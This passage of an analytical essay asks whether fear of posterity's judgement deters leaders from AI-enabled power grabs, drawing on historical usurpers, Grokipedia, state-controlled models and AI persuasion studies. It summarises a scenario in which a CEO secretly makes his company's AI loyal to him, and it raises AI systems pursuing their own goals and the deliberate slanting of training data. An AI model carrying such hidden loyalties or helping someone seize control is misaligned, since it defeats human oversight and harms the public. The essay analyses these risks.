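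Altman asked how Anderson thought he was doing compared with other chief executives who had gained a lot of power, and asked for an example of something he had done that showed corruption. Anderson mentioned OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, but said he did not think money was Altman's motive. When Anderson asked what it felt like to have so much influence, Altman said it felt "shockingly the same as before", and that people can get used to anything step by step.

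Altman's answer is very weak evidence of whether he would ever abuse his power, because almost anyone would give a modest answer on a stage. But his remark about getting used to things is plausible, and it fits Davidson's description of someone who keeps taking the next step that increases his power. If each step feels normal, he may never stop to ask how he will be remembered.

Anderson also suggested that a small group of experts and company heads meet to agree on safety limits. Altman said he was more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted, and that its AI could talk to everybody on earth and learn their collective preferences. The company would choose the questions and count the answers, so even though this sounds more democratic than a private summit, the public would need some way to check the result.

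When Anthropic offered shares to the public in 2026, it had to describe its founders' power in a filing. It called its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL. The word "stewards" implies that the founders will look after the company for other people, not simply use it for themselves. Together they hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Any four of them can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

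Anthropic also has a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. An NDTV opinion columnist doubts that having seven founders is much of a check, because they are close colleagues who share strong beliefs about AI and may agree too easily.

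A company can get into serious trouble for misleading investors, but the claim that a founder is "distinctly equipped" to be a steward is hard to disprove, so the arrangements themselves are better evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which carries a Reuters report on an earlier draft, the founders pledged 80% of their personal shares in the company to charity. The NDTV columnist puts each founder's wealth at about $20 billion. If nearly all of that is in Anthropic shares, each is promising to give away around $16 billion. The pledge suggests that money is not their main motive, but it is weaker evidence about whether they want power, since they kept control of the deciding vote.

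Sharing that vote among seven people limits what any one of them can do. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX's share offering, which concentrated power in Musk. But the limit applies only to decisions that come to a vote, and a chief executive who wanted to give AI systems a secret loyalty would not ask the other founders to vote on it.

### What they say about posterity

Only a few of the public statements concern how later generations will see the present. The best known is Zuckerberg's remark about Augustus's harshness and the long peace that followed, made in a 2018 interview in *The New Yorker* and partly reproduced in Vervaet's article in The Conversation. Zuckerberg then asked what the trade-offs were, and said that the peace had not come for free and that Augustus "had to do certain things". He took so many photographs of Augustus's statues on his honeymoon that his wife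 joked about three people being on the trip, and the couple named their second daughter August.

Many people who are fascinated by Augustus have never wanted to rule anything, so Zuckerberg's admiration does not mean he plans to imitate him. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that the peace involved harm, although "had to" makes the harm sound necessary. His remark is better evidence of what he thought posterity forgives. Anyone who believes that two centuries of peace can redeem Augustus's reputation has less reason to expect later generations to condemn a usurper who governs successfully. Such a person might care about his legacy as much as Washington did, yet conclude from history that seizing power would not ruin it.

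Company heads also tend to expect people to look back favourably on the era they are helping to create. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in February 2025 that it would be remembered as "the beginning of a golden age of innovation", according to TIME. Altman ended his TED interview by saying he hoped his children's generation would look back on people today with pity and nostalgia because their lives were so limited. Neither man was talking about how he himself would be remembered. But a leader who is confident that AI will make people much better off could easily assume that they will be grateful to whoever was in charge.

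Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, has described a much darker form of the legacy motive. On the podcast *Making Sense*, he reportedly said that some of the people building superhuman AI have accepted that it may end in catastrophe, as long as their name is on the result. The source is *Why AI Builders May Have Already Accepted Catastrophe*, an AI-assisted summary of the episode that does not name any of the builders. This is very weak evidence that anyone thinks this way, because it is a second-hand account of what Harris said about other people's private thoughts.

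If even one powerful person would want to be the one who replaced humanity, with nobody left to remember it, the threat of disgrace would not deter him. He would be seeking a hard legacy with no soft legacy. But Harris's claim is about people who would accept a catastrophe caused by AI, and someone who accepts that risk may not want to rule over other people.

### What a public promise is worth

Leaders who would never seize power and leaders who secretly plan to do so both have good reasons to condemn dictatorship in public, so their statements do little to help us tell them apart. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a particular leader would seize power if he could. If 95% of leaders who wouldn't seize power condemn dictatorship, and 90% of those who would also condemn it, hearing him do so should lower our estimate only to about 4.7%.

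A public promise may still affect what a leader does later. If someone who has spent years warning about AI authoritarianism then makes himself a dictator, critics will quote his own words and call him a hypocrite as well as a usurper. Suppose this raises the penalty for condemnation in the model from 100 points to 150. With the same 95% and 80% chances as before, power would have to be worth about 150 points to him, up from 108, before he had a reason to try. But a leader who puts the chance of condemnation at only 10% would still have a reason to try on grounds of reputation alone, since his result falls only from +31 to +24.

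The promise is also weaker if he can reinterpret it. He could say that taking control was the only way to keep his promise to prevent an AI dictatorship. A specific commitment is harder to reinterpret than a general one about liberty, especially if other people can check it. For example, thezvi expects Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company even if its rivals do not. If those evaluators had enough access to look for secret loyalties, they would be much better protection than a chief executive's public opposition to dictatorship.

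### The people who would actually try

Even an accurate survey of how much leaders care about their legacy could mislead us about usurpers, because of a selection effect that Davidson describes in his rough Forethought note on human takeover. Suppose 80 of 100 leaders care a great deal about their good name, and each of them has a 1% chance of seizing power if given the opportunity. The other 20 do not care, and each has a 20% chance. If all 100 had the opportunity, we would expect 0.8 usurpers from the first group and 4 from the second, so about 83% of usurpers would come from the one-fifth of leaders who did not care.

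Surveys of serving politicians therefore mainly cover people who will never seize power. The study of dictators' obituaries has the opposite problem, since it covers only people who gained it. To measure how much the legacy motive restrains people, researchers would need to compare leaders who had a similar opportunity to seize power, only some of whom took it. They would also need evidence of what those leaders cared about before they chose.

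Davidson expects people who would seize power for themselves to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Narcissists crave admiration, so some likely usurpers may care more than most people about their image, but they may also be unusually sure that they deserve praise. Many usurpers could therefore care strongly about their legacy without being much restrained by it.

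He also thinks that whether people seize power depends less on their long-term goals than on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate with others and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom. If so, the wish to be remembered well is an unreliable restraint, because it is itself a long-term goal and a leader may decide that seizing power would help achieve it.

However, Davidson thinks a usurper might behave better once he was secure. People with these traits often mistreat others because they gain something by it, and a world leader with enormous wealth and technology would have less to gain. A good name might be one of the few things he still lacked, so concern for his legacy could influence how he governed, as it seems to have influenced Taizong, even though it had not stopped him from taking power.

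## Do later generations condemn usurpers

A leader who cares about posterity will hold back only if he expects later generations to condemn him. Machiavelli thought that anyone, wise or foolish, would blame people who destroy republics. The modern evidence is mixed, partly because later generations include groups that often disagree. Historians may agree about what a ruler did while the public remembers something else. Governments, which award honours and write textbooks, may ignore both historians and the public. Yongle, for example, kept his honours as a legitimate emperor long after private historians had begun writing about his predecessor's reign, which he had tried to erase.

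### Voters who bring dictators back

In *Why We Elect Former Dictators and Their Children* (2026), the political scientist James Loxton reports that former dictators or their children have won the presidency or the prime minister's office in about one-fifth of all new democracies since the mid-1970s. He explains this through two opposing forces, "authoritarian inheritance" (the electoral benefits of roots in a dictatorship) and "authoritarian baggage" (the liabilities).

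A dictator's family can inherit links to rich business people and a political brand that voters like, as Loxton told Selcuk Gultasli in a 2026 interview, *Democratic Backsliding Is Driven More by Populism than Authoritarian Successor Parties*. Parties that grew out of dictatorships benefit from such an inheritance even more often than families do. Of the democracies founded between the 1970s and 2010, roughly three-quarters had such a party as a serious competitor, and more than half voted one back into office. Loxton thinks a dictator's daughter has little choice but to embrace the old regime and present it as a golden age, because she can't credibly distance herself from it as a party can.

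In Peru's 2026 presidential election, Keiko Fujimori campaigned on the record of her father, Alberto Fujimori, who ruled the country autocratically in the 1990s. A section of her campaign website called "Positive Legacies" credited him with ending hyperinflation and defeating a guerrilla movement. She had already reached the second round of three presidential elections and narrowly lost each time. Her father's name probably helped her get that far, but it may also have lost her the few extra votes she needed.

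Loxton argues that some people who vote this way remember the old regime well and liked it, because they felt safer or found life more predictable. But he thinks many Filipinos were misled about Ferdinand Marcos, who declared martial law in 1972 and stayed in power until 1986. Loxton calls Marcos's government essentially a kleptocracy. When Marcos's son ran for president, he called his father a genius, and supporters spread flattering videos about his father's rule. The son won in 2022, apparently with a lot of support from people too young to remember that rule.

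However, an election win does not necessarily mean that voters think well of a usurper. Hugo Banzer, who seized power in Bolivia in a 1971 coup, became its elected president in 1997 with only about 22% of the vote, because no candidate had a majority and congress chose him. Even a majority may depend on voters who dislike the old regime but dislike the other candidate more. Someone who votes for a dictator's daughter may just think that she should not be held responsible for what her father did.

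Loxton's one-fifth is also a share of countries, not of dictators. Suppose each new democracy has five former dictators or dictators' children who might run for the top job, and each has an independent 4.4% chance of ever winning it. About a fifth of the countries would then elect at least one, although more than 95% of these people would never win. The figure can understate forgiveness too, because people may admire a dead dictator whose children stayed out of politics.

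### Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan

Two generals seized power in South Korea less than twenty years apart, and South Koreans have judged them very differently. Park Chung-hee took over in a coup in May 1961. James West's *Martial Lawlessness* (1997), a law journal article about the prosecution of two later presidents, recounts that Park had made himself president for life by 1972. In 1975 his government hanged eight men for plotting against the state, and a court cleared them more than thirty years later. The head of his intelligence agency shot him dead in October 1979.

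Yet Park remains popular. In a 2024 Gallup Korea survey, about a quarter of South Koreans named him as the president they liked most, second to the liberal Roh Moo-hyun. Voters also elected his daughter, Park Geun-hye, as president in 2012, though she lost office in a corruption scandal.

Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in December 1979, less than two months after Park's death. On 17 May 1980 he declared martial law nationwide, dissolved parliament and arrested opposition politicians. When students in Kwangju (now usually spelled Gwangju) protested, he sent in paratroopers, who beat and bayoneted passersby as well as demonstrators. The government counted 191 dead, including 23 soldiers, while dissidents claimed 2,000 or more. Chun's government said that North Korean agents had organised the protests, but West reports that nobody produced credible evidence of this.

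In a 2021 Gallup Korea survey, about seven in ten people said Chun had done more harm than good, while about six in ten said Park had done more good than harm. Economic growth alone can't explain the difference, because the economy grew fast under both men. The Kwangju killings probably explain much more of it. West mentions a mid-1990s poll at Seoul National University in which students overwhelmingly called the killings the greatest tragedy in Korea since 1945. The academics who designed the poll had expected the students to choose the Korean War, which killed far more people.

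### Prosecutors leave Chun to history

Officials twice declined to put Chun on trial after he left office. In October 1994 prosecutors concluded that he and his allies had committed mutiny in 1979, but said a trial would divide the country and the people had already judged the men through parliamentary hearings. President Kim Young-sam said their guilt should be left to the judgement of history.

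In July 1995 prosecutors refused to bring charges over Kwangju. They argued that the military regime had made its actions under martial law politically valid by effectively taking control of the state, so courts could not judge those actions. People later summed up this position as "A successful coup cannot be punished", according to Daum News' *Sentenced to death and prison but ultimately walking free* (2023). It resembles vindication by the outcome, except that the usurper only has to win power and doesn't have to govern well.

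Leaving Chun to the judgement of history would have protected him from the people he had harmed, who were still alive and wanted a trial. Within weeks, more than 5,000 university teachers had called for him to be punished, and about 120,000 Catholic clergy and church members had signed a petition for a special law. Students boycotted classes. That autumn the public learned that Roh Tae-woo, Chun's ally and successor as president, had kept huge secret funds.

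Kim changed his position. On 21 December 1995 parliament passed a special law to allow the prosecutions, and the Constitutional Court upheld it against the objection that it was retroactive, as Yi-Li Lee explains in *The Korean Constitutional Court and Kwangju Massacre*. In August 1996 a court sentenced Chun to death for crimes including insurrection and the Kwangju killings. The Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the Judge Sentence Jeon Du-hwan to Death?* describes the judgement as a precedent that even a successful coup could be punished. An appeals court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, which the Supreme Court confirmed in April 1997.

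The reversal is good evidence that winning does not permanently protect a usurper. But it also depended on circumstances that Chun could hardly have foreseen in 1980. Kim had joined forces with Roh's party in 1990 and was losing popularity because he seemed to be protecting the two men. In April 1994 he had also forced the last eight generals in Chun's private network out of the army, which left Chun with fewer military allies. The scandal over Roh's secret funds mattered too. In a November 1995 poll, taken only weeks after the scandal began and sixteen years after Roh helped to lead the coup, 80% of respondents in Seoul called him the country's most loathsome politician.

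Chun's punishment did not last long either. Kim pardoned both men in December 1997 for the sake of "national unity", although Daum News cites one poll in which 73.8% of respondents opposed unconditional pardons and another in which 63.3% opposed an amnesty. Chun never apologised. He refused to pay about half the money he owed the state, and in his memoir he again blamed North Korea for Kwangju. He died at home in 2021, aged 90.

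The dispute about his reputation has continued. In February 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the memoir had distorted what happened at Kwangju, and his widow and son must pay damages, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court*. His own grandson has called him a mass murderer and apologised to the victims. But people still spread false claims about the uprising, even after a trial and thorough documentation of the massacre.

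### Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law

On 3 December 2024 another South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Unlike Park and Chun, he had come to power through an election, and he was trying to extend his power over the rest of the state. Citizens and parliamentary staff blocked the soldiers while lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within six hours of declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

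In February 2026 a court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. He had argued that the opposition's repeated impeachments and budget cuts made it impossible to govern. The judges replied that a president has to settle such conflicts by constitutional means, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. They also held that stopping parliament from working for a substantial period can count as insurrection, even without abolishing it. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view in Chun's case, according to the University of Hong Kong's summary, *Supreme Court Decision 96Do3376*.

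That conviction is not final. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and an appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using presidential guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In December an appeals court gave him 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

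Yoon's punishment is weak evidence about how later generations judge usurpers, because he failed, and contemporaries usually condemn failed usurpers. His case is a better test of whether an earlier usurper's disgrace restrains a later leader. Yoon had been the country's chief prosecutor, so he must have known that a court had sentenced Chun to death, but he still declared martial law. He may not have thought Chun's example applied to him, since he still maintains that the declaration was not an insurrection and that he only meant to warn the opposition. After the verdict, his lawyers predicted that the truth would come out in "the court of history" (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*). Hitler and Castro had said much the same at their trials.

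Chun's bad reputation may still have helped to defeat Yoon. Regan and colleagues write that the declaration revived dark memories of authoritarian rule, and this probably made people quicker to rush to parliament. If so, the memory of Chun influenced the people who resisted Yoon more than it influenced Yoon. Their resistance also depended on soldiers being reluctant to shoot, and an AI-enabled power grab would not need human soldiers.

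### Suharto becomes a national hero

Indonesia's government has given its highest honour to a usurper, General Suharto. In 1965 a group of officers kidnapped and killed six generals, and Suharto blamed the Communist Party. Over the following months the army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people. Suharto took over most of President Sukarno's powers in March 1966 and ruled until an economic crisis and mass protests forced him to resign in 1998. Prosecutors charged him with corruption in 2000, but judges accepted that he was too ill to stand trial, and he died in 2008 without ever being convicted.

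On 10 November 2025 President Prabowo Subianto named Suharto and nine other people national heroes. Demonstrators had rallied in Jakarta against the plan, and hundreds of activists and academics had signed a letter opposing it. They objected to the killings and corruption under Suharto, and said the award betrayed the movement that had forced him out. The ten also included Marsinah, a young factory worker who was murdered in 1993, under Suharto's rule, after she took part in a strike.

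An official honour like Suharto's may reveal little about the opinion of anyone but the person who grants it. Prabowo was a general under Suharto and was once married to his daughter, so he had personal reasons to improve Suharto's name. But some Indonesians were already nostalgic for Suharto. For years they have put stickers on trucks that show him smiling and asking, in Javanese, whether life wasn't better in his day. We can't tell from the stickers how many people agree, or whether those who do are considering anything besides the cost of living.

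### Chileans reconsider the 1973 coup

A usurper's reputation can also improve decades after it seems settled. General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973, and his government killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people. About 44% of voters still supported keeping him in power in a 1988 referendum. He lost, but he remained head of the army for another ten years and died in 2006 without having been convicted.

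In 2013, about one in six Chileans told the pollster CERC-Mori that the armed forces had been right to carry out the 1973 coup. By 2023 more than a third said so, although the official count of the dead had not fallen. One possible explanation is that people judge the past partly by how they feel about the present, and by 2023 many Chileans were worried about crime and unhappy with a left-wing government. If so, support for the coup could fall again when the mood changes.

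In December 2025 Chileans elected José Antonio Kast, who once said that Pinochet would have voted for him if he were still alive. In an April 2026 post for The Loop, a political science blog, Anitta Kynsilehto argues that his victory may reflect a broader rewriting of political memory, and that Chileans are beginning to forget what must never happen again. Loxton also names Chile as a country where young people who never lived under the dictatorship have fantastical ideas about it. The election is weaker evidence for this than the polls are, because Kast campaigned mainly on crime and immigration, so people could vote for him without admiring Pinochet.

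### What separates the condemned from the forgiven

The five rulers discussed here who kept power for years differ in several ways that might explain how people treat them now.

| Ruler | Economy under his rule | How his rule ended | Conviction for seizing power or for killings | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Fast growth | An aide shot him in 1979 | None | Remains popular; voters elected his daughter |
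| Chun | Fast growth | He stepped down in 1988 after mass protests | Death sentence, then life, then a pardon | Most of the public condemns him |
| Suharto | Fast growth, then collapse | He resigned in 1998 during a crisis | None | National hero since 2025 |
| Pinochet | Deep slumps, then growth | He lost a referendum in 1988 | None | Public divided; more support for the coup in 2023 than in 2013 |
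| Marcos | Growth on borrowed money, then collapse | He fled in 1986 | None | Voters elected his son |

Good economic results probably improve a usurper's reputation, but people condemn Chun even though the economy did well under him. Voters can also be wrong about how the economy was doing forty years ago. Marcos left his country deep in debt, and his son still won the presidency by promising a return to better times.

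Chun is the only one of the five whom a court convicted of seizing power. His bad reputation may have led to the trial rather than resulted from it, since prosecutors charged him only after huge protests by people who already condemned him. The trial probably still made some difference. West says that many Koreans supported it because they hoped it would finally establish what had happened at Kwangju. A conviction also makes it harder for later admirers to claim that nobody proved the charges.

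The number of victims does not reliably predict whether later generations will condemn a usurper. Suharto's army and its allies killed at least 250 times as many people as died at Kwangju, even on the dissidents' figure of 2,000 for Kwangju. Whether survivors can speak and whether other people sympathise with them seems to matter more. In May 1994, 322 people, including relatives of the Kwangju dead, filed the criminal complaint that prosecutors rejected the next year. Indonesians who survived the killings of 1965 spent decades under suspicion as communists. Suharto's government also made schoolchildren watch a yearly film about the murder of the generals that taught them to see the communists as the villains.

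Powerful friends also help usurpers escape condemnation. Prabowo could honour Suharto because people from the old regime had kept their careers after it fell. Pinochet's command of the army made any early trial dangerous. Kim removed Chun's friends from the army before letting prosecutors act.

Park's popularity also suggests that people may condemn usurpers mainly for killing and stealing, and much less for breaking the rules about who may govern. Park and Chun both broke those rules, but few people died in Park's coup and he had no reputation for enriching himself. Davidson thinks a bloodless AI-enabled takeover is possible. If the public mostly objects to bloodshed, the person behind such a takeover could reasonably expect a reputation closer to Park's than to Chun's, and concern for reputation would be a weaker deterrent.

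The simple model from the first section gives a rough idea of how much this difference matters. Among people who took a side in the 2021 survey, about 30% thought Park had done more harm than good, and about 80% thought so of Chun. If we use those shares as the chance of condemnation, a leader with a 95% chance of success gets −7 if he expects Park's reputation and −102 if he expects Chun's. Even if he expects Park's, then, seizing power is slightly worse for his reputation than declining. But he would still go ahead if holding power were worth more than about 7 points to him, which is a very low threshold.

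### The missing base rate

We can't estimate from these cases how often later generations condemn usurpers. They are famous, and several are in the news because of a recent honour, election or conviction. Even if the five were a random sample, counting two of them as condemned would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A leader who wants encouragement can also choose his own examples, such as Augustus and Napoleon, both of whom have admirers.

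To do better, researchers would need a list of all attempts to seize power over a long period, including failed ones. The roughly 400 coup attempts that Wiblin mentioned would be a start. But lists of coups often leave out leaders like Yoon, who already hold office and try to escape its limits, so researchers would have to add them.

They would then measure each person's reputation at fixed intervals, perhaps 10, 25, 50 and 100 years after the attempt. Fixed intervals matter because a study of Pinochet in 2013 would have reached a different answer from one in 2023. At each point they would record separately what historians wrote, what the public thought and how the state had honoured or punished the person. They would also record how many people died, how the economy did, who governed afterwards and what schools taught, since five cases are far too few to separate their effects.

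The public's opinion would be the hardest to recover, because few countries have polls from before the 1940s. Researchers could use substitutes such as street names, popular biographies and the names parents gave their children. But a dictator can order streets to be named after him, and can frighten people into praising him in biographies or naming their children after him, so researchers could give more weight to evidence from after his allies had lost power.

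Comparing usurpers with other leaders would be just as important. If historians are harsh about most rulers of a troubled country, a usurper's poor reputation may have little to do with how he took power. Researchers could compare each usurper with lawful leaders of the same country and period, and with people who had a similar chance to seize power and refused. The second comparison would show how much of a good reputation leaders keep by refusing, which is only an assumption in the simple model.

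With 200 successful seizures, researchers could estimate the rate of condemnation to within about 7 percentage points either way, if the cases were independent. They might also find that most usurpers are neither condemned nor praised. Few people outside a country can name the officers who seized power there for a year or two in the 1960s, and many people inside it have probably forgotten them too. A leader who wants fame might find obscurity more discouraging than infamy, but someone who used advanced AI to seize control of a major power would probably be remembered.

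## Who would write the history after an AI-enabled seizure

Later generations would almost certainly remember someone who used AI to take control of a major power, but they might not know that he had seized it. South Koreans can argue about Park and Chun because they know how the two generals came to power. A chief executive deciding whether to attempt an AI-enabled power grab has to guess whether people will know how he came to power.

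### A seizure that nobody announces

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is an invented scenario about the head of a leading AI company. He wants the best future for humankind, but he also likes being in control, and in 2027 he fears that the government will push him aside. He secretly makes the company's AI systems loyal to himself, and they keep serving him after the government puts a committee in charge of the company.

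By late 2028 his AI runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or writes the code for them. It promotes favourable stories about him and makes unfavourable ones harder to find. It also writes his speeches and advises him on his appearance. A personality cult grows around him. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people and holds the real power, as Japan's shoguns did under powerless emperors. The public learns of his dominance so slowly that it becomes "a joke, then a meme, then a fait accompli".

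Taizong had to explain the deaths of two princes, and Yongle a civil war. This chief executive has nothing to explain, because nobody ever announces a usurpation and the country still has a president and a Congress. A historian who wanted to call him a usurper would first have to show that he had seized power at all.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI systems do not themselves take over. Someone who thought an AI takeover was as likely as not would have to halve those figures to get the overall chance. The figures are guesses, and they do not cover how likely such a dictator would be to keep a good reputation afterwards.

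The scenario also makes several assumptions in his favour. One company has a commanding lead, nobody can reliably check what its AI systems are loyal to, and the systems are much better at politics than any person. If they were only slightly better, promoting him gently might not be enough to put him in charge, since plenty of other people are also trying to influence politics, and promoting him more heavily would attract attention.

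A leader who used AI to seize power would also face the risk that an AI he believed was loyal to him might be pursuing its own goals, a possibility Daniel Filan raised on AXRP. In that case, the AI would control what anyone wrote about him.

### Encyclopedias written by AI

Taizong needed historians, who had standards of their own, but someone who owns a capable AI system can have it write the history. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company's model, Grok, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", as Ngo (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, Grok would add missing information and delete errors, and the company would then retrain it on the result. A model retrained on history that its previous version had rewritten would learn its owner's corrections,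 and might have little other evidence to check them against.

The company, xAI, launched an online encyclopedia called Grokipedia that October. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), its first version borrowed heavily from Wikipedia but had longer articles and looser standards for sources, and it sometimes cited conversations with Grok. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Grok was both suggesting and approving most of the changes. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that the two encyclopedias give largely the same account of politics and conspiracies, but Grokipedia uses more moralised language and emphasises conflict more. Earlier research summarised in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) found that they differ most on political and controversial subjects.

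None of this shows that Musk uses the encyclopedia to help his friends. Koch and Posztos (2026) tested that possibility in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* by comparing the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They used a program to estimate whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. For example, where Wikipedia says that the governor of Ohio signed a law restricting abortion, Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program rates that sentence as almost certainly written by a conservative.

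In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography was further to the right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. The difference seems to come from the politicians' own views. Among the 1,022 with a voting record in Congress, more conservative politicians had biographies that appeared further to the right on both sites, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters.

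They then found that Grokipedia treated 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 about the same as 31 Republicans in similar races without his money. The groups are small, so the test could have missed a modest favour, and it did not cover how Grokipedia treats Musk himself. But the result is some evidence that an encyclopedia does not automatically become propaganda for its owner's allies. If the model does write in the voice of supporters, though, a ruler with a personality cult could get a flattering biography without asking for one.

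An xAI employee made a more direct attempt to protect Musk's name. In February 2025, according to The Decoder, the employee told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company confirmed the change and said nobody had authorised it. The employee only had to edit an instruction, whereas Taizong had to argue with his minister for permission to read a history. But the instruction became public while Musk and Trump were still at the height of their power.

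Other AI systems still cite Grokipedia far less than Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report that a March 2026 analysis found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in those systems' answers, against roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. A chief executive today could expect to own only one of many accounts of himself, so to control who writes about him, he would have to take over or crowd out the others.

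### Models under state control

China's government can already make every company in the country restrict its models' output. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public, and the rules forbid content that harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the five foreign models.

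Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the difference. But the difference was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, and the Chinese model that refused least dated from before the rules took effect.

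A usurper who wanted people to forget an event would probably prefer models that evade questions about it to models that openly refuse, because readers are less likely to notice that something is missing from an evasive answer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that counting only open refusals underestimates how often models fail to answer political questions in Chinese.

He could also influence other people's models. Language models learn from huge collections of internet text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched one such collection for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the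 matching documents came from a known government or news site, so readers of the rest would have had little reason to suspect where the words came from.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, a small American model, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, almost 80% of the time it answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did. Waight and colleagues report a similar leaning in commercial models. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3% of cases. Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but co-author Messing has since found that newer ones complete phrases from state media even more often.

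Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and probably unintentional. A usurper could exert it on purpose by filling the internet with his version of events and waiting for other companies to collect it as training data. People can detect the Chinese slant by asking the same question in English. A usurper in the United States would be slanting English text, which makes up the largest share of training data, so readers would have a harder time finding an unaffected version for comparison.

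### Which documents would survive

Digital records are easy to copy, but their owner can change them without leaving a mark. Grokipedia publishes a log of the edits readers suggest and Grok's decisions on them. When DiResta and Robertson compared this log with copies saved by Columbia University's Tow Center, they found that many suggestions once listed as accepted were now listed as rejected. These included nine of the ten earliest suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales, although the article seemed to contain the suggested edits.

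The cause was probably clumsy software. In March 2026 someone seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia at once, and the log could no longer find the passages its entries referred to. xAI may not have noticed, whereas Yongle deliberately erased his nephew's reign from the calendar. But outsiders could prove that the log had changed only because other outsiders had kept a copy. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had likewise kept an old Grokipedia biography that cited invented articles, so the journalist Charlie Savage could show it to readers, as he explains in Savage (2026), *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*.

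The documents that could prove an AI-enabled seizure would be messages and technical records inside one company, much rarer than copies of an encyclopedia. In the scenario, the chief executive plots with an AI in unrecorded conversations, so a later historian would have nothing like Taizong's court diary to work from.

AI could also make a search for incriminating papers far more thorough. Yongle's officials had to read more than a thousand memorials to decide which to burn, whereas an AI system could read every email a government or company had ever stored. We assumed earlier that a ruler has a 90% chance of finding each hidden copy of a book, which gives him only a 12% chance of finding all 20. If AI raised his chance of finding each copy to 99%, his chance of finding all 20 would be about 82%. His critics would have to hide around 200 copies to reduce his chance of finding them all to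 13%.

A leader who seized power might be able to discredit genuine records without destroying them. If he released thousands of convincing forgeries, some flattering and some absurdly hostile, a genuine memo would look like another fake. Historians could still check it against other evidence, but the public might stop paying attention to any of these documents.

### What people would believe

A true account does a usurper little harm if nobody believes it. The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI arguing for it, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement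 again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

The AI beat every group of human persuaders, even though the best could win £1,000 and the debaters chose the issues and prepared for hours.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
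| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it to a debater's typing speed and made it write messages of similar length. Under those limits, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

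Listeners' sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false. If this also holds for history, people who hear a false account of a seizure of power from a fluent AI will not reliably notice.

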